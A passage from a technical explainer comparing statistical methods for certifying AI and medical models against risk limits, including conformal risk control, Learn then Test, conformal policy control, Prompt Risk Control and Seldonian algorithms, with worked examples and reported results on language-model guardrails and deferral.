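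One repair replaces each record's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that applying the same repair to the average loss is less conservative, but the guarantee then holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

If no setting satisfies the rule, conformal risk control uses the most cautious one, which the proof assumes is acceptable for every case. For the hospital, that means clearing nobody. The method therefore always returns a setting, but that setting may be useless.

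### Expected loss and high probability

Let D be the calibration data and s(D) the setting chosen from them. Learn then Test guarantees that

Pr(R(s(D)) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and conformal risk control guarantees that

E[R(s(D))] ≤ τ.

The probability in the first guarantee is over the calibration data alone, as in Seldonian algorithms. The second guarantee averages over both the calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

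Neither guarantee implies the other at the same τ. If half of all possible calibration sets led to a true error rate of 5% and the other half to 15%, the average would be 10%, but half the hospitals using the method would exceed a 10% limit. Conversely, a method can satisfy a δ of 5% and still have an average error rate above τ if its rare failures are severe enough.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an expected-loss guarantee on a model that finds polyps in medical images. They set a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp's pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was just within the limit, as guaranteed, but by a normal approximation the rate was above 10% in about 45% of splits. Although some of that spread comes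 from the limited number of test images, a method that aims for an average just below the limit will exceed it in nearly half of its calibrations.

In return, the expected-loss guarantee needs less data. With a 10% limit, nine error-free records are enough, compared with 29 for an exact test at δ = 0.05. With a 0.1% limit, the numbers are 999 and 2,995.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the high-probability version when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration data. The choice also depends on how often the cutoff is recalibrated. A hospital that sets one cutoff and uses it for years relies on a single sample of data, so good results elsewhere won't make up for a bad cutoff. A company that recalibrates every week may reasonably care about the average across calibrations.

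A user who wants both can tighten the limit. If the expected error rate is at most 0.5%, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is at most 0.5/10, or 5%.

The names of these methods do not reliably indicate which guarantee each one gives. For example, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses "CRC" for a scan of 200 thresholds with a failure probability δ, which is the type of guarantee that Learn then Test gives.

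### Conformal policy control

Changing a threshold doesn't help when the harm depends on which action a policy takes. *Conformal Policy Control* adjusts the policy itself, by limiting how much more often it may take an action than a policy already known to be acceptable. The method has five steps:

1. Start with a safe policy, π₀, whose average loss is at most τ.
2. Record its actions and their losses, and set some of these records aside for calibration.
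3. Train a new policy, π₁, in any way.
4. Use the calibration records to choose a cap, β, on the ratio π₁/π₀.
5. Choose actions from the capped policy by rejection sampling.

The capped policy's probabilities are proportional to

min(π₁(a), β·π₀(a)).

In the earlier insulin pump example, 1,000 days of records show low blood sugar on 5% of low-setting days and 20% of high-setting days. A new policy would use the high setting on 60% of days instead of 20%. Suppose the patient will accept low blood sugar on up to 10% of days.

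| Cap β | Days on high setting | Estimated days with low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% (the old policy) | 8.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 10.1% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 60% (the new policy) | 14.3% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated by importance sampling, with an allowance added for the worst outcome on the next day. The method starts with the smallest cap and raises it until the estimate would exceed 10%. Here it would stop at a cap of about 0.96, with the high setting used on 32% of days.

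In rejection sampling, the pump draws a setting from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁). It always accepts the low setting but accepts the high one only 32% of the time. After each rejection it draws again, which takes about 1.7 draws a day. For a language model, each draw is a whole response, so a tight cap can take a lot of computation.

If no cap passes, the method returns the safe policy. The user must already know that this policy meets the limit, since the proof assumes it.

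The guarantee on expected loss is also slightly weaker than τ. It is

τ + max(τ, B − τ)·ε,

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the cap tends to change when one calibration record replaces another. With τ at 10%, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 10.9%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are impractical to compute over many rounds of improvement, so the method approximates them in practice.

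### Medical answers and designed molecules

The medical experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests a different part of the paper, an extension of conformal risk control to losses like the chatbot's error rate. It used about 4,850 health questions, 70% of them for calibration. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had answered the questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into claims. The method dropped claims below a confidence threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of the remaining claims in each answer would be false.

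The researchers tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, each on 25 random splits, and the average share of false claims never exceeded the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and conformal risk control with the conservative repair, and often many more. Part of its advantage over Learn then Test comes from its weaker guarantee, which limits only the expected share of false claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the limit applies to the share of claims it judged false rather than the share that are medically false.

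The capped policy had a harder test in a simulation of molecular design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored them. Some sequences were infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training. The cap limited this share while the scores improved.

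Limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that allows most attempts to fail can save money in a laboratory, but it would be far too loose for a medical treatment. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for using caps where each failure hurts someone than for using them to make exploration more efficient.

### Can a Seldonian algorithm do the same?

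The paper says its method and Seldonian algorithms share a goal, and that neither kind of guarantee is always better. It calls the Seldonian guarantee "conditional", which could mislead readers because that guarantee still averages over patients.

According to the paper, conformal policy control differs most from Seldonian algorithms in that it can make an unsafe model safe to deploy. A Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution, but "it cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm".

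The Seldonian safety test can be applied to a model that is already trained, because it needs only the model's results on held-out data and its proof doesn't depend on where the model came from. For example, a hospital can run the test on a model it bought and get the usual guarantee, as long as the vendor never used the hospital's test records.

A test alone can only accept or reject a model, as the paper says, but a Seldonian algorithm can also adjust one by treating each cap as a candidate. In the insulin example, a cap of 0.6 would pass a t-test with δ at 0.05, provided the user chose it in advance or with separate data. To get this stronger guarantee, the pump would use the high setting on 23% of days instead of 32%. High-confidence policy improvement did something similar in 2015 by mixing a new policy with the current one before testing the result.

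The real differences are that conformal policy control limits expected loss, doesn't need separate data for choosing the cap, and always returns a policy.

### Prompt Risk Control

Companies often adjust a chatbot by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies high-probability tests to a list of candidate prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt that passes meets the user's limit. The user can then use the same data to pick the most helpful prompt that passed.

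The method needs only the model's responses, so it works on a model that can be reached only through a provider's interface. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the guarantee no longer applies.

A limit can also apply to a share of responses instead of an average. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues required at least 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with δ set to 0.05. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 requests, using Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke the limit on new requests, while the most helpful prompt that had passed the test met it. The two prompts meant nearly the same thing to a human reader. One told the chatbot to "share wisdom, and be friendly", and the other told it to spread positivity and be kind. The limit would still allow extremely toxic answers to up to 7.5% of requests.

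They also estimated what would happen if users became hostile. They had toxicity scores for 40,000 responses to ordinary requests, but none for responses to 38,961 requests from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Reweighting the ordinary requests to resemble the hostile ones gave an upper bound of 0.0154 on the median toxicity score for hostile requests. The true median was 0.00083, so the bound without reweighting, 0.00078, was slightly too low. The reweighted bound held, but it was almost 19 times the true median. The median also depends little on the rare responses that matter most in an attack.

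If no prompt passes, the method returns an empty set, and Zollo and colleagues suggest improving the model before deployment. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead trains one model that accepts the desired level of caution as an input. Users can then change that level without retraining, but this requires being able to train the model first.

### Recent uses with language models

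Much of the work in 2026 is about when a language model should act and when it should hand over to a person. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model states its confidence in each answer and defers to a human when that confidence is below a certified threshold. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate on the questions the model answers itself.

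*ConformalGuard* (2026) limits false alarms when language models sort items such as emails. At 50,000 legitimate emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 to human reviewers. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) limits how often an AI agent wrongly reuses a stored result. It compared four ways of correcting for testing 100 thresholds, two of them based on Learn then Test. None broke its guarantee in any of 18 combinations of limit and δ, but the combinations reused the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent trials.

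Threshold methods need scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a safety filter that reasons before giving a verdict were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

They also need calibration data that resemble real use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter that checks AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. The calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 1.6%. When the researchers changed the wording of requests and the format of source documents, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter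 threshold also cut the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the user states | What it guarantees | Data and access | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | g and δ | Chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ | Training and held-out data; usually control of training | No Solution Found |
| Learn then Test | Loss, τ, δ and a list of settings | All passing settings meet the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ | Calibration data; the model's outputs | Empty list |
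| Conformal risk control | Loss and τ | Expected loss is at most τ | As above, with a loss that never rises as caution increases | Most cautious setting |
| Conformal policy control | Loss, τ and a safe policy | Expected loss is at most τ plus a stability term | Safe policy's records; probabilities of actions under both policies | Safe policy |
| Prompt Risk Control | Loss, type of limit, τ, δ and a list of prompts | All passing prompts meet the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ | Typical requests; the model's responses | Empty list |

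Conformal policy control requires knowing how likely the model was to produce its responses, which restricts its use more than is apparent from the table. A company that buys access to a chatbot can usually read its responses but may not be able to get their probabilities.

Adjusting a setting takes much less computation than retraining, but it can only select among behaviors the model already has. If a model's risk scores are no better than chance at separating sick patients from healthy ones, a stricter cutoff clears fewer people, but still at random. Training under a constraint, as HC-RLHF does for language models, can change what the model has learned. A user can do both, but changing a cutoff or a prompt after the safety test creates a new model, which needs its own test on fresh data.
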